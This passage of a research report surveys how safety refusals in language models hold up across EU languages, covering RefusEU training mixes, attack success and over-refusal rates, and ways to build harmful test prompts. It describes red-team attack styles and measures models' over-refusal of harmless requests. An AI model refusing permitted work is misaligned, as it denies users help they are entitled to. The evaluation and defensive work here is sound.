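These findings are consistent with a harm signal that fades gradually. Plainly harmful requests leave a usable signal even in Amharic, but the finer signal that separates requests about weeds from requests about dogs is much weaker. If so, training a model to refuse more readily would catch the plain cases but could also increase over-refusal. Belarusian has a large close relative in Russian, which may be why it behaved more like English than like Bashkir. Slovak and Slovenian also have larger relatives. Basque has none, and Maltese is a Semitic language, so the Belarusian result is less reassuring for them. None of these studies examined activations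 for Irish, Maltese or Latvian.

### RefusEU

The most detailed European experiment on this question used RefusEU, a set of training and test data in 12 official EU languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, by Krasnodębska and Kusa of the Polish research institute NASK and Lipani of University College London, describes how they built the data and what they trained with it. The data covers six languages here called larger (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six here called smaller (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). The paper calls the smaller six low-resource, but judged by share of Common Crawl, only Latvian is.

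The researchers took 14 harm categories from Llama Guard's list and added ten styles of attack, such as slang, role play and deliberate misspellings. They used DeepL to translate example crimes, styles and instructions that they had in Polish from earlier work. Language models then wrote more than 100,000 harmful requests in each language. Two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, labelled the requests, and the researchers kept only those that both labelled unsafe. Language-identification software removed requests in the wrong language.

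For each remaining request, Llama 3.1 70B, instructed to refuse, wrote the good answer, and a version of the same model that doesn't refuse wrote a harmful one as the bad answer. A pair was kept if both guard models labelled the refusal safe and at least one labelled the other answer unsafe. This left 2,889 pairs per language for training and 1,400 requests per language for testing, 100 in each category. The training pairs are spread less evenly across categories, with 350 on violent crime but only 35 on suicide and self-harm.

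One researcher then checked English machine translations of 100 pairs per language. All 1,200 refusals were safe, which NASK describes on the project page as 100% accuracy for the sampled pairs. But only 81% of the supposedly harmful answers were dangerous, and only 57% in German. Checking in translation also hides bad grammar. The paper's example of a Slovak refusal begins "Omlouvám sa", which joins a Czech verb to a Slovak pronoun.

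Models wrote all the requests from examples that began in Polish, so the set may miss what people in Latvia or Portugal would ask. The two guard models that chose the requests also scored the answers, and GPT-4o mini decided where they disagreed. If both guard models overlook some kind of harm in Latvian, requests involving it never enter the test, and answers containing it count as safe. The reported rates could therefore be too low, particularly if guard models are less reliable in the smaller languages.

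The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for ordinary instruction-tuned models. This table and the next use averages recalculated from the paper's rates for individual languages, because several of its printed averages do not match those rates.

| Model | Six larger languages | Six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.8 | 3.7 |
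| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.7 | 35.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English requests and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. The larger 70B version did so for only 5.6% of the Latvian requests, so its refusals transferred better from English. The exact figures need some caution because the paper reports the 8B model's rate in Polish as 2.3% in one place and 13.2% in another, without explaining the difference.

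OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stayed below 2% in every language, but it usually replied with the same short refusal in English. For requests in the six smaller languages, only 14% of its answers were in the language of the request.

### Four training mixes

To find out which languages a model needs in its safety training, Krasnodębska and colleagues started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusals other developers had removed. They retrained these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. Take a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's shed. The preferred answer is a refusal, and the rejected one explains how to force the lock. DPO adjusts the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely relative to the explanation, using a frozen copy of the model as the point of comparison. For each pair, it tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

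$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}|x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}|x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the request, y⁺ the refusal and y⁻ the harmful answer. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls towards zero as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. Every pair in RefusEU prefers a refusal, so a model could also reduce the loss by learning to refuse everything.

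The researchers compared four mixes of languages. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "right language" column gives the 8B model's language consistency in the six smaller languages.

| Model or training mix | Training pairs | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 8B, right language | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | – | 2.0 | 18.5 | 99.7 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
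| Refusals removed | – | 59.8 | 59.0 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Balanced, all 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 70.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 69.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 49.1 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 63.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

For the 70B model, balanced training worked best. After English-only training, the attack success rate averaged 9.1% across the smaller languages, with rates of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Balanced training reduced the average to 0.8%.

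In the paper's table, balanced training left the 8B model with an average rate of 3.5% across all 12 languages, the highest of the four mixes. Training on everything except English left the lowest, 2.1%. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's text, repeated on NASK's project page, that balanced training also gave the lowest rates for the 8B model.

Even the 70B result does not show that the variety of languages made the difference, because the balanced mix had twelve times as many training pairs as the English one and so gave the model far more training in refusing. A fairer comparison would give every mix the same number of pairs. Results may also vary from one training run to another. The 70B model's rate in Polish was 8.3% with English left out and 0.6% with the balanced mix, although both mixes had the same number of Polish pairs.

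How well safety training in high-resource languages carries over to other languages also depends on the model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) measured this with MultiJail, a ten-language test from 2023. After training only on high-resource languages, Gemma 2 9B had an attack success rate of 3.9%, while Qwen3 8B had a rate of 23.4%. Adding other languages to the training made the transfer more stable.

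### Safe answers in the wrong language

The 8B model's low rates of harmful answers after training are less impressive because it often answered in the wrong language. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to 3.6% of the Slovak requests, but only 23% of its answers were in Slovak. After balanced training, which included 2,889 French pairs, it still answered French requests in French only 22% of the time. The 70B model almost always used the right language.

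When a model refuses a harmful Slovak request in English, it withholds the harmful help, but the user may not understand the refusal, and the response does not show that the model's safeguards work in Slovak. Testers who report only the attack success rate would miss these problems. Language consistency measures whether the model replies in the user's language, but not whether its Slovak is any good.

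The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. They report that safety carries over well between Polish and Czech and between Spanish and Portuguese. Training on Spanish left a failure rate of only 1.9% in Portuguese, and training on Portuguese left 2.1% in Spanish. But training on Latvian left a rate of 18.0% in Lithuanian, a closely related language, which was higher than the Lithuanian rate after training on Polish or German.

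After training in French, 1.9% of the model's answers to Slovak requests were harmful, compared with 5.0% after training in Slovak and 6.1% after training in Czech. But the French-trained model answered in Slovak only 8% of the time. The Italian-trained model answered in Slovak 79% of the time, and 25.3% of its answers to Slovak requests were harmful. Much of the apparent transfer between languages may therefore be a switch to English, where the model refuses more reliably.

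### Effects on general ability

Training lowered scores only slightly on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With the balanced mix, the average fell from 52.4% to 52.0% for the 8B model and from 73.0% to 72.7% for the 70B model. The paper concludes that multilingual safety training need not harm general performance by this measure.

The researchers also tested whether the models could still write, which a multiple-choice test does not show. They gave the models 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and a model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. After balanced training, the 70B model's average score for correctness in the smaller languages fell from 4.2 to 3.3, and in Latvian it fell from 4.0 to 2.6, a substantial loss for a help desk. Over-refusal could explain part of the drop, but the paper does not report how many of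 the everyday tasks the model refused. The 8B model's correctness scores are identical to its fluency scores for the larger languages after training without English, and for the smaller languages with its refusals removed. This is probably a copying error, so the 8B correctness scores are a poor basis for conclusions.

The small model's answers in the smaller languages improved when EuroLLM-9B, an earlier version of the European public model, translated the task into English and the answer back. Even the original Llama 3.1 8B improved this way. A developer with a small model might get better answers from good translation than from making the model write in Latvian, although each translation step can introduce errors.

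RefusEU's test set has no harmless requests, so its results cannot distinguish a well-trained model from one that refuses too much. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a published Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU and found an attack success rate of 0.0% on MultiJail, averaged over nine languages other than English. Italian is the only European language among the nine and the only one in RefusEU. They published no over-refusal rate for the model, so the 0.0% could reflect excellent transfer to other languages or a model that refuses nearly everything.

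### Training on harmful and harmless requests together

Neuwinger and colleagues' own training method includes harmless requests from the start. They turned 2,000 English requests into templates, which their software used to build a much larger set in 44 languages. The software filled gaps in the templates with dangerous items to make requests the model should refuse, and with ordinary items to make requests it should answer. Nearly three-quarters of the training signal came from general instructions, so that the model would not forget its other tasks.

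The model then went through preference training on answers it had produced itself. For the 2025 version of Apertus 8B, this stage used 58,272 pairs, 91% of which taught the model to answer a harmless request it might have refused. The table shows percentages before and after both stages. The first two columns of results come from the multilingual version of HarmBench, and the last from an English test of school mathematics.

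| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Mathematics, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Before this training, Apertus 1.5 had a low attack success rate but refused many harmless requests. The training improved both measures, so the trade-off was not inevitable. Olmo, however, refused far more harmless requests than before. All four models got worse at mathematics, which the researchers think may reflect the quality of their general training examples.

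The results for individual languages are the best evidence so far that safety training can work in Europe's smallest languages. The 44 training languages included Slovak and Latvian but not Irish, Maltese, Basque, Catalan or Galician. The table shows attack success rates in percent before and after training.

| Language | In the safety training | Apertus 8B (2025) | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
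| English | Yes | 5.5 → 0.9 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 9.9 → 0.2 |
| Slovak | Yes | 8.1 → 1.1 | 35.0 → 1.4 | 16.4 → 2.0 |
| Latvian | Yes | 9.5 → 1.1 | 21.2 → 3.9 | 18.9 → 3.2 |
| Irish | No | 10.6 → 1.8 | 10.8 → 1.5 | 4.6 → 0.6 |
| Maltese | No | 10.1 → 1.0 | 10.4 → 6.0 | 8.4 → 1.5 |
| Basque | No | 13.7 → 1.7 | 15.0 → 4.0 | 29.2 → 1.5 |
| Catalan | No | 16.6 → 1.0 | 17.7 → 1.8 | 12.3 → 1.1 |
| Galician | No | 11.7 → 0.8 | 14.6 → 2.2 | 14.0 → 0.8 |

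Olmo's rates of unsafe answers before training suggest how failures to recognise harmful requests combine with failures to refuse them. Olmo was safest in English and least safe in Slovak, a language it probably understands well enough to give harmful help but had little practice refusing in. The rate was lower in Irish and Maltese than in Slovak, perhaps because Olmo's answers in those languages were too poor to be useful.

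After training, the rates fell nearly as far in the languages left out as in those included. For Apertus, the average fell from 11.0% to 2.3% across the 16 languages left out, and from 10.2% to 1.1% across the training languages. This transfer would be hard to explain if the models had no usable signal for harm in Irish or Basque, so it supports the view that many of the failures happen because the models don't act on the signal they have.

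The test favours this training because the same method produced the training and test requests, and closely related models checked the training data and judged the answers. When another developer's models judged the answers, attack success still fell for Apertus and Llama, the two models checked this way. On OR-Bench, an English over-refusal test from outside the project, Apertus's over-refusal rate fell from 83% to 35%, but Llama's rose from 5% to 25%.

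Other methods of transferring safety from a model's dominant language to smaller ones have worked less well. One of them, MPO, trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in its dominant one, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B trained this way, its attack success rate on MultiJail in languages other than English was 3.9%, slightly higher than the original model's 3.3%.

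They also applied their own training to the Apertus 8B base model, which had never been trained to refuse. The resulting model had an attack success rate of 1.5% and an over-refusal rate of 7.7%, close to the results for the instruction-tuned version. Prelude and TildeOpen exist only as base models, so their developers could teach refusals in many languages from the start instead of repairing English refusals later.

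## Finding or making test prompts in each language

A tester who wants to compare a public model in Maltese and English needs similar harmful requests in both languages. Many are available in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports that a 2025 review by Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of 144 published datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models were in English only.

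The most recent large review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), does not update that share because it left out studies that dealt only with English. A Google Scholar search in May 2025 returned about 2,500 papers. The reviewers screened titles and abstracts until two consecutive pages of results had nothing relevant, and stopped at page 10, so they probably looked at only about the first hundred. This gave them 43 papers. The references in Röttger's review added 19, and an AI search tool added another 10. After removing duplicates, they read 68 papers in full and kept 43 of them.

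Those studies cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18. About 90% of the datasets include at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, while fewer than 11% include any Uralic language, the family that includes Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian. Datasets with 24 or more languages are rare.

The review almost certainly missed some tests, as its limitations section states. It probably undercounts purely national tests, because it says it left out papers on a single language, although ten of its datasets cover only one. Even its French count is slightly low, because its list of French datasets omits PolygloToxicityPrompts, which NASK's researchers used to test models in French. The search was also too early to include two of the most useful datasets for Europe, RefusEU and the one described in *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues,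 2025).

### Which European languages have refusal tests

Many safety datasets do not test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A toxicity test checks whether a model produces insults, threats or hate speech, and a bias test checks whether it repeats stereotypes. A model that politely explains how to commit a burglary could pass both. Toxicity was the most common subject in the 43 studies, so a language can have several safety datasets but no good test of refusals.

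The table shows some of the best-known multilingual sets, with sizes from Krasnodębska and colleagues, Ning and colleagues, and the RefusEU paper.

| Set | Main purpose | Languages | Prompts | Origin of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefusEU (test part) | Refusal | 12 | 16,800 | Generated by models |
| M-ALERT | Safe answers to harmful requests | 5 | 75,000 | Machine translation |
| LinguaSafe | Refusal, recognising harm, over-refusal | 12 | 45,000 | Local, translated and transcreated |
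| MultiJail | Refusal | 10 | 3,150 | Manual translation |
| Aya Red-teaming | Refusal | 8 | 7,419 | Written by people |
| RTP-LX | Toxicity | 28 | 38,000 | Transcreated from English |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | Toxicity | 17 | 425,000 | Text found online |

Toxicity and refusal tests can give quite different results for the same model. On RTP-LX, a toxicity test, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of the English prompts and 11.0% of the Slovenian ones. On RefusEU, a refusal test, the rates were 0.6% and 33.7%. A tester who used only RTP-LX would have found a gap of about 9 percentage points between the two languages instead of about 33.

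Some toxicity tests give the model the start of a text and check how it continues. This is an advantage for testing public models, because a base model such as Prelude can continue a text without being trained to answer requests.

RefusEU, M-ALERT and LinguaSafe are the prompt sets most relevant to Europe for testing how models answer harmful requests. Together they cover 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

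| Language | RefusEU | M-ALERT | LinguaSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German, French, Italian, Spanish | Yes | Yes | No |
| Czech | Yes | No | Yes |
| Portuguese, Polish, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian, Latvian | Yes | No | No |
| Hungarian | No | No | Yes |
| Bulgarian, Croatian, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Irish, Maltese, Romanian, Swedish | No | No | No |
| Catalan, Basque, Galician | No | No | No |

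Eleven official languages and all three regional ones are missing from all three test sets. The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain these gaps. Latvian has a refusal test among them and Dutch does not, although Dutch has about twenty times as much text in Common Crawl. RefusEU comes from a Polish institute, which may explain why Central Europe and the Baltic states are better covered than Scandinavia.

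A language missing from this table may still have a test elsewhere. RTP-LX covers all 12 RefusEU languages and 16 others, though only for toxicity. Some countries also have national sets. NASK's researchers generated attack prompts in Polish before they built RefusEU, and FrenchToxicityPrompts has 50,000 French prompts for testing toxicity.

Researchers have also used software-made requests to test refusals in the missing languages. Kanepajs and colleagues translated their requests into every official language, but the review lists that set as unreleased. Neuwinger and colleagues produced harmful requests in 60 languages, including Irish, Maltese, Basque, Catalan and Galician. A tester can therefore get some kind of harmful request in any of the 27 languages fairly quickly, though getting good ones is harder, to a degree that depends on the method.

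To see what each method changes, suppose an English list contains "How can my buddy Mike take the rap for my $200 speeding ticket?" and the tester needs it in Finnish, which none of the three sets includes.

### Machine translation

Machine translation is the quickest method, and the review lists eight studies that relied on it alone. The tester sends an English list to a service such as Google Translate or DeepL, which translates it almost instantly. Software can then score each translation. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) suggests ranking the translations and redoing them until the overall score passes a threshold. The only real work is checking the translations, ideally by someone who speaks the language, but many projects check only a sample or none at all.

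Some translation projects leave out the languages that most need tests. *Towards Cross-Lingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) describes machine translations of five well-known English tests of knowledge and reasoning into 20 other languages. At least three official EU languages are not covered.

In the speeding request, "take the rap" is the phrase most likely to be mistranslated. A poor translation could turn it into something about rap music, and the model's harmless answer might then count as a successful attack, as with the mistranslated Latvian requests. Such errors are not visible in the final percentages, so a tester has to read the prompts, or at least those the model answered.

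Even a perfect machine translation keeps foreign details, such as the name Mike and amounts in dollars. Foreign content is a serious flaw in a test of knowledge. *Multilingual European Language Models* points out that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, includes questions that depend on American history and religion, which are a poor measure of how well a model reasons in a European language. In a refusal test, a foreign name usually does no harm, but a foreign law can. A 19-year-old who asks how to buy beer is asking for help to break the law in the United States, and also in Lithuania, where the minimum age is 20. In Finland the purchase is legal, so answering the same question is harmless.

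### Professional translation and EU MMLU

A professional translator works from the English text, a second one revises the translation, and someone settles disputed terms. A Finnish translator would know what "take the rap" means and might write "ottaa syyt niskoilleen", roughly "take the blame onto his neck". The translator would probably keep Mike and the 200 dollars, because the job is to reproduce the request, not adapt it to Finland.

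MultiJail, a manually translated safety test set, has only 315 requests per language. The most ambitious European example of manual translation is EU MMLU, which tests knowledge rather than safety. The European Commission's translation department released this EU version of MMLU in summer 2026, with more than 1,000 questions. The first release lists 16 official EU languages, and the department plans to add the rest. The Commission had described the project as a response to the lack of high-quality multilingual test sets.

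Slator reported that staff translators and students translated the questions without an AI draft and revised each other's work. Student project managers ran the workflow, and the department's language units advised on terminology. Starting without a draft matters because people who correct machine output tend to keep its phrasing, including mistakes that read well.

*Fair Multilingual AI*, an article by Interprefy, which sells live translation, reports that nearly 250 student translators and project managers from 21 universities took part in the project. That is a lot of people for about 1,000 questions, but the project was also meant to train them. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026), which covers work on 11 languages, mentions methodological, administrative and workflow problems.

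Interprefy names 15 of the 16 languages. They include Irish, so people have made a test from scratch in one of the two EU languages with the least web text. The sixteenth is probably English, the language of the original questions. If so, EU MMLU does not yet exist in Bulgarian, Danish, Estonian, Finnish, Latvian, Maltese, Spanish or Swedish.

The department also published quality criteria for multilingual tests, which it hopes will become a European standard. According to Interprefy, the criteria cover accurate translation, how well a model reflects EU values, and how it handles idioms, humour, cultural references, date and number formats, and politeness.

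Most of these criteria would be useful in a safety test. Checks on idioms and politeness would catch requests in a register that no real user would use with a chatbot. The criterion on EU values affects what counts as harmful. Denying the Holocaust, for instance, is legal in the United States but a crime in Germany and several other member states. A safety test would also need a criterion that the translated request be as harmful as the original.

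Parts of the production method would transfer well. The Commission employs translators for every official language, including Maltese, and a second translator would probably have caught errors like the Latvian ones. The same questions exist in every language, so the results can be compared. EU MMLU's licence also lets anyone reuse and adapt it.

But translation errors are harder to catch in harmful requests than in exam questions. Each MMLU question has a correct answer, so if every good model passes a question in English and fails it in Hungarian, someone will check the Hungarian translation. A harmful request has no answer key, so when every model refuses a mistranslated one, the result looks like a success.

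The work would also be unpleasant. Unlike the questions about law or economics that students can translate as part of a degree, a refusal test includes requests about suicide, child abuse and terrorism. Ning and colleagues gave the people who worked on LinguaSafe psychological support and regular check-ins. A university would presumably have to do the same and let students decline the work, which would make it harder to find enough people who speak a small language.

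The Commission's plan does not cover Catalan, Basque and Galician because they are not official EU languages. But adding a regional language to a finished test set is not necessarily a big job. The NTEU test set for machine translation has about 1,000 matching sentences in all 24 official languages. A native translator later added Catalan by working from the English and Spanish versions, and AINA, a Catalan language project, funded the work.

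Some regional languages have better versions of IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions, than several official languages do. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) lists the origin of each European version. Native speakers or professional translators prepared or checked the versions in Catalan, Basque and Galician, as well as in Danish, German, Greek, Spanish, Estonian, Finnish and Swedish. Bulgarian, Croatian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Slovak and Slovenian have only machine translations with some adaptation. HiTZ, a Basque research centre, published the Basque and Galician versions. Groups like this could probably make a refusal test too, if someone paid for it.

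### Transcreation

In transcreation, the writer keeps the purpose of a request and changes whatever would sound foreign. Mike becomes Mikko and the dollars become euros. The fine is harder to adapt, because Finland has fixed charges for minor speeding but bases fines for serious speeding on the driver's income. Keeping the fine at about 200 euros makes the offence minor. For a serious offence, the fine might have to depend on what Mikko's friend earns.

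LinguaSafe is the most detailed example of the method. Ning and colleagues, most of them at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it for 12 languages, of which English, Czech and Hungarian are official in the EU. For the requests that came from English datasets, they used this procedure:

1. Google Translate or a language model makes a first translation.
2. A language model lists its errors as critical, major or minor, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the translation would work as a safety test in the new language.
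3. If the score is too low, a model rewrites the translation using the list of errors.
4. A native or near-native speaker reviews the result, corrects it, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 5.

A second person reviews at least 10% of the entries. Safety experts and cultural consultants look at a random 5% and at every entry with a confidence score of 3 or less.

Under the guidelines, reviewers adapt names so that they still suggest the same age, sex and social status. They convert sums of money to a similar value in the local currency, and change addresses, telephone numbers and dates to the local format. They replace idioms with local ones. Some details have to stay the same, such as the nationality in a request that tests prejudice against that nationality.

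To see how much this helped, Ning and colleagues sampled 500 transcreated entries from Bengali and Malay. With plain translation by a language model, 71% of the Bengali entries and 36% of the Malay ones had errors. After the full procedure, 12% and 3% still did. The error categories include matters such as an unconverted currency, so the 71% and 36% are not rates of wrong meaning. The paper reports no such check for Czech or Hungarian, so its evidence for European languages is indirect.

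The rules let transcreators make a request more harmful than the original but never less. This sensibly prevents softened translations, but it makes languages harder to compare. If the Hungarian prompts end up more harmful than the English ones, models may refuse them more readily, because blatant requests are easier to recognise, or the answers they do give may be worse. Part of the difference between the languages would then come from the prompts.

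Local detail creates the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A question about a fixed fine differs slightly from one about a fine based on income. Transcreation makes a test more realistic in each language, but it also makes comparisons between languages less exact.

### Collecting and writing prompts in the language itself

None of the methods described so far produces a request that only a Finn would think of. For example, a Finnish writer who isn't working from an English list might ask how to understate last year's income to get a lower speeding fine, a request that an American list is unlikely to include.

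Translated prompts also draw much less toxic text from models than prompts that occur naturally in the language, according to earlier research cited by Ning and colleagues. They therefore collected part of LinguaSafe from online forums and social media, and asked native speakers and language experts to find more, especially material that depends on local culture. They used two guard models to pick out the harmful texts, then grouped similar sentences by computer to remove near-duplicates. They consulted local laws when covering crimes.

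Forum text often consists of statements, such as insults or sweeping claims about women in technology. These can be used to test whether a model recognises harm, but they contain no request for the model to refuse. For a refusal test, someone has to turn them into requests or write requests from scratch.

Writing prompts from scratch takes the most labour and produces small datasets. The Aya Red-teaming set, written by hand in eight languages, has 7,419 prompts, or about 930 per language. It separates harms recognised everywhere from local ones, which is a good approach for Europe. CIVICS, also written by hand, covers socially sensitive topics and has 699 prompts in total.

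Handwritten prompts tend to suffer more from uneven coverage than from bad grammar. Five writers in Tallinn may produce many requests about fraud and hardly any about weapons because of who they are. The review notes that even manually annotated prompts can lack variety. Quotas help, and LinguaSafe's guidelines call for at least 20 examples of each kind of bias, and at least 25 at each of four levels of severity in every language. The lowest level is for harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones, so testers can also use the set to measure over-refusal.

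Four language models rated the severity of each entry, and people then reviewed the ratings. On a sample of 500, Ning and colleagues compared the resulting labels with those that people had given unaided. Agreement was 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

LinguaSafe stopped at 12 languages because local material was hard to collect and there were too few people to review it. A European project could find both problems harder, since it would need twice as many languages, several of them with fewer speakers than any in LinguaSafe.

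### What the mixed set found in Czech and Hungarian

Ning and colleagues ran nine models on LinguaSafe and gave each a vulnerability score in every language. Lower scores are safer. Each score is the average of two parts. The first comes from a multiple-choice task where the model picks out the unsafe prompts from a list of five. The second is the rate of unsafe answers when the model receives the prompts as ordinary requests.

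| Model | English | Czech | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 14.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 16.2 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.6 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 29.9 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 36.6 | 34.3 |

All nine models scored worse in Czech than in English, though the difference was tiny for Claude and GPT-4o. In Hungarian, these two scored about twice as badly as in English. Llama and Qwen scored slightly better in Hungarian than in English, which would be unexpected if the Hungarian prompts were simply harder.

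Claude's row probably contains an error. Its scores in the 12 languages average 15.5, while its scores in the five categories of harm average 12.0. The paper states that the two averages are the same, and they are for GPT-4o and Llama. The models are also old, and half of the score measures whether a model can spot unsafe prompts in a list, not whether it refuses them.

The mixture of methods adds to the uncertainty because the paper does not break down the results by whether an entry was local, translated or transcreated. If Hungarian has a larger share of local material than Czech, the difference between their results may come from the material. A test that mixes methods should label each prompt with its origin and report results separately for each origin, which would take almost no extra work.

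### Prompts written by a model

A language model can also write harmful requests directly in the target language, as in RefusEU, with very little human labour. For the speeding example, the tester might give the model a category (non-violent crime), an offence (lying to the police about who was driving) and a style (youth slang).

How well it works depends on the language and on the model that writes the prompts. In a first trial, the researchers asked two models for 500 harmful requests in each language and checked how many were actually unsafe.

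| Requests that were unsafe, % | English | Polish | Slovenian | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Mistral Small 24B | 97.6 | 97.0 | 71.0 | 61.6 |
| Written by Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 38.8 | 20.6 | 33.8 |

Llama wrote unsafe requests far more often in English than in Slovenian. Guard models filter out most of the failed attempts, but the remaining requests may cover a narrower range in Slovenian than in English. The models also did not always follow the requested style, which a reviewer found in 88 of 100 Latvian samples but only 61 of 100 Polish ones.

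Generated requests can also contain mistakes that a native speaker would see at once. A Czech example in the RefusEU paper opens with "Jako bys mohl" ("as if you could") instead of "Jak bys mohl" ("how could you"). The paper's English translation, "How you could", hides the mistake.

Test prompts may also contain invented facts. A Slovak request in the same paper asks how to misuse someone else's technology as defined in Act No. 454/2019 on intellectual property. Slovakia's copyright law is Act No. 185/2015, so the citation looks made up. A request about Mikko's speeding fine could also cite a section of the Finnish Road Traffic Act that does not exist. The model under test might then reply that it knows of no such law, and a judge would have to decide whether that is a refusal.

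### A common core and a local part

Testers of a European public model should choose a method based on what they want to know. Comparing Maltese with English requires the same requests in both languages, and professional translation with a second translator is the best of these methods for producing them. For German or Spanish, machine translation is a reasonable substitute if speakers check a good sample. It is much riskier for Maltese and Irish because few people are available to find the errors.

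The tester should report results for locally written requests separately from this common core, because a failure rate on Maltese requests about Maltese matters has no English counterpart. Translating those requests into English would provide one. This would reverse the usual practice of starting with American prompts, and would show whether a model answers harmful questions about Malta because of the language or because of the subject.

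## Running the tests on European public models

A company that runs a closed model decides how it is set up, but someone who downloads a public model has to choose the version, the instructions that precede each request, any filters, and how the software picks each word. Testers who choose differently can publish quite different safety scores for a model of the same name.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions

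A refusal score for Prelude 9B would mean little, because its makers say it has no refusal behaviour. The 2025 version of Apertus 8B shows how such a score can mislead. Neuwinger and colleagues ran the same multilingual tests on its base and instruction-tuned versions and got the following results, in percent.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 14.2 | 10.3 |
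| Attack success, WildGuardMix | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| Over-refusal, HarmBench | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| Over-refusal, WildGuardMix | 44.3 | 12.5 |
| Toxicity, PolygloToxicityPrompts | 45.9 | 4.7 |

On WildGuardMix, the base model looks three times as safe as the instruction-tuned one. It also appears to refuse 44% of harmless requests, although nobody trained it to refuse. The WildGuardMix requests are long and elaborate, and a base model may continue the text or go off topic. The judge probably counted many of these replies as refusals.

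The base version scored about ten times worse on the toxicity test, which only requires a model to continue a text. Testers could run this kind of test on Prelude now, but they can't test refusals until there is an instruction-tuned version.

That version had not appeared by early December 2026, when OpenEuroLLM still listed it as "coming soon". *oellm-9b-256k-sft*, by birgermoell, describes an experimental model derived from Prelude as the first stage of an OpenEuroLLM post-training experiment. The experiment mainly tested memory for long texts. The model found a passphrase hidden in up to 262,000 tokens of filler in all 40 attempts. It scored 23.2% on a set of 1,368 tasks in several languages, and a sample of its Swedish contained errors of fact and grammar. The model card lists "No completed safety evaluation" among the limitations. OpenEuroLLM's own release may behave quite differently,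 so a refusal score for this model would not apply to it.

An "instruction-tuned" model may come in several versions. The Apertus developers published a separate copy after each main stage of later training. The first stage used 3.7 million examples, of which only about 16,000 taught refusals. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8B model refused 3.6% of the hardest requests in OR-Bench, the English over-refusal test, after the first stage and 81.5% after the last. For the 70B model, the figure rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, but a tester who downloads the wrong copy will still get a very different result.

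### System instructions and filters

A system message is text that software places before the user's request, usually without showing it to the user. The model card *EuroLLM 9B Instruct 2512* suggests one that introduces the model as an assistant giving "safe, educational and helpful answers". The developers warn on the same card that they have not aligned the model to human preferences and that it may produce harmful content. The system message on LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5* page, for people who run the model on their own computers, includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

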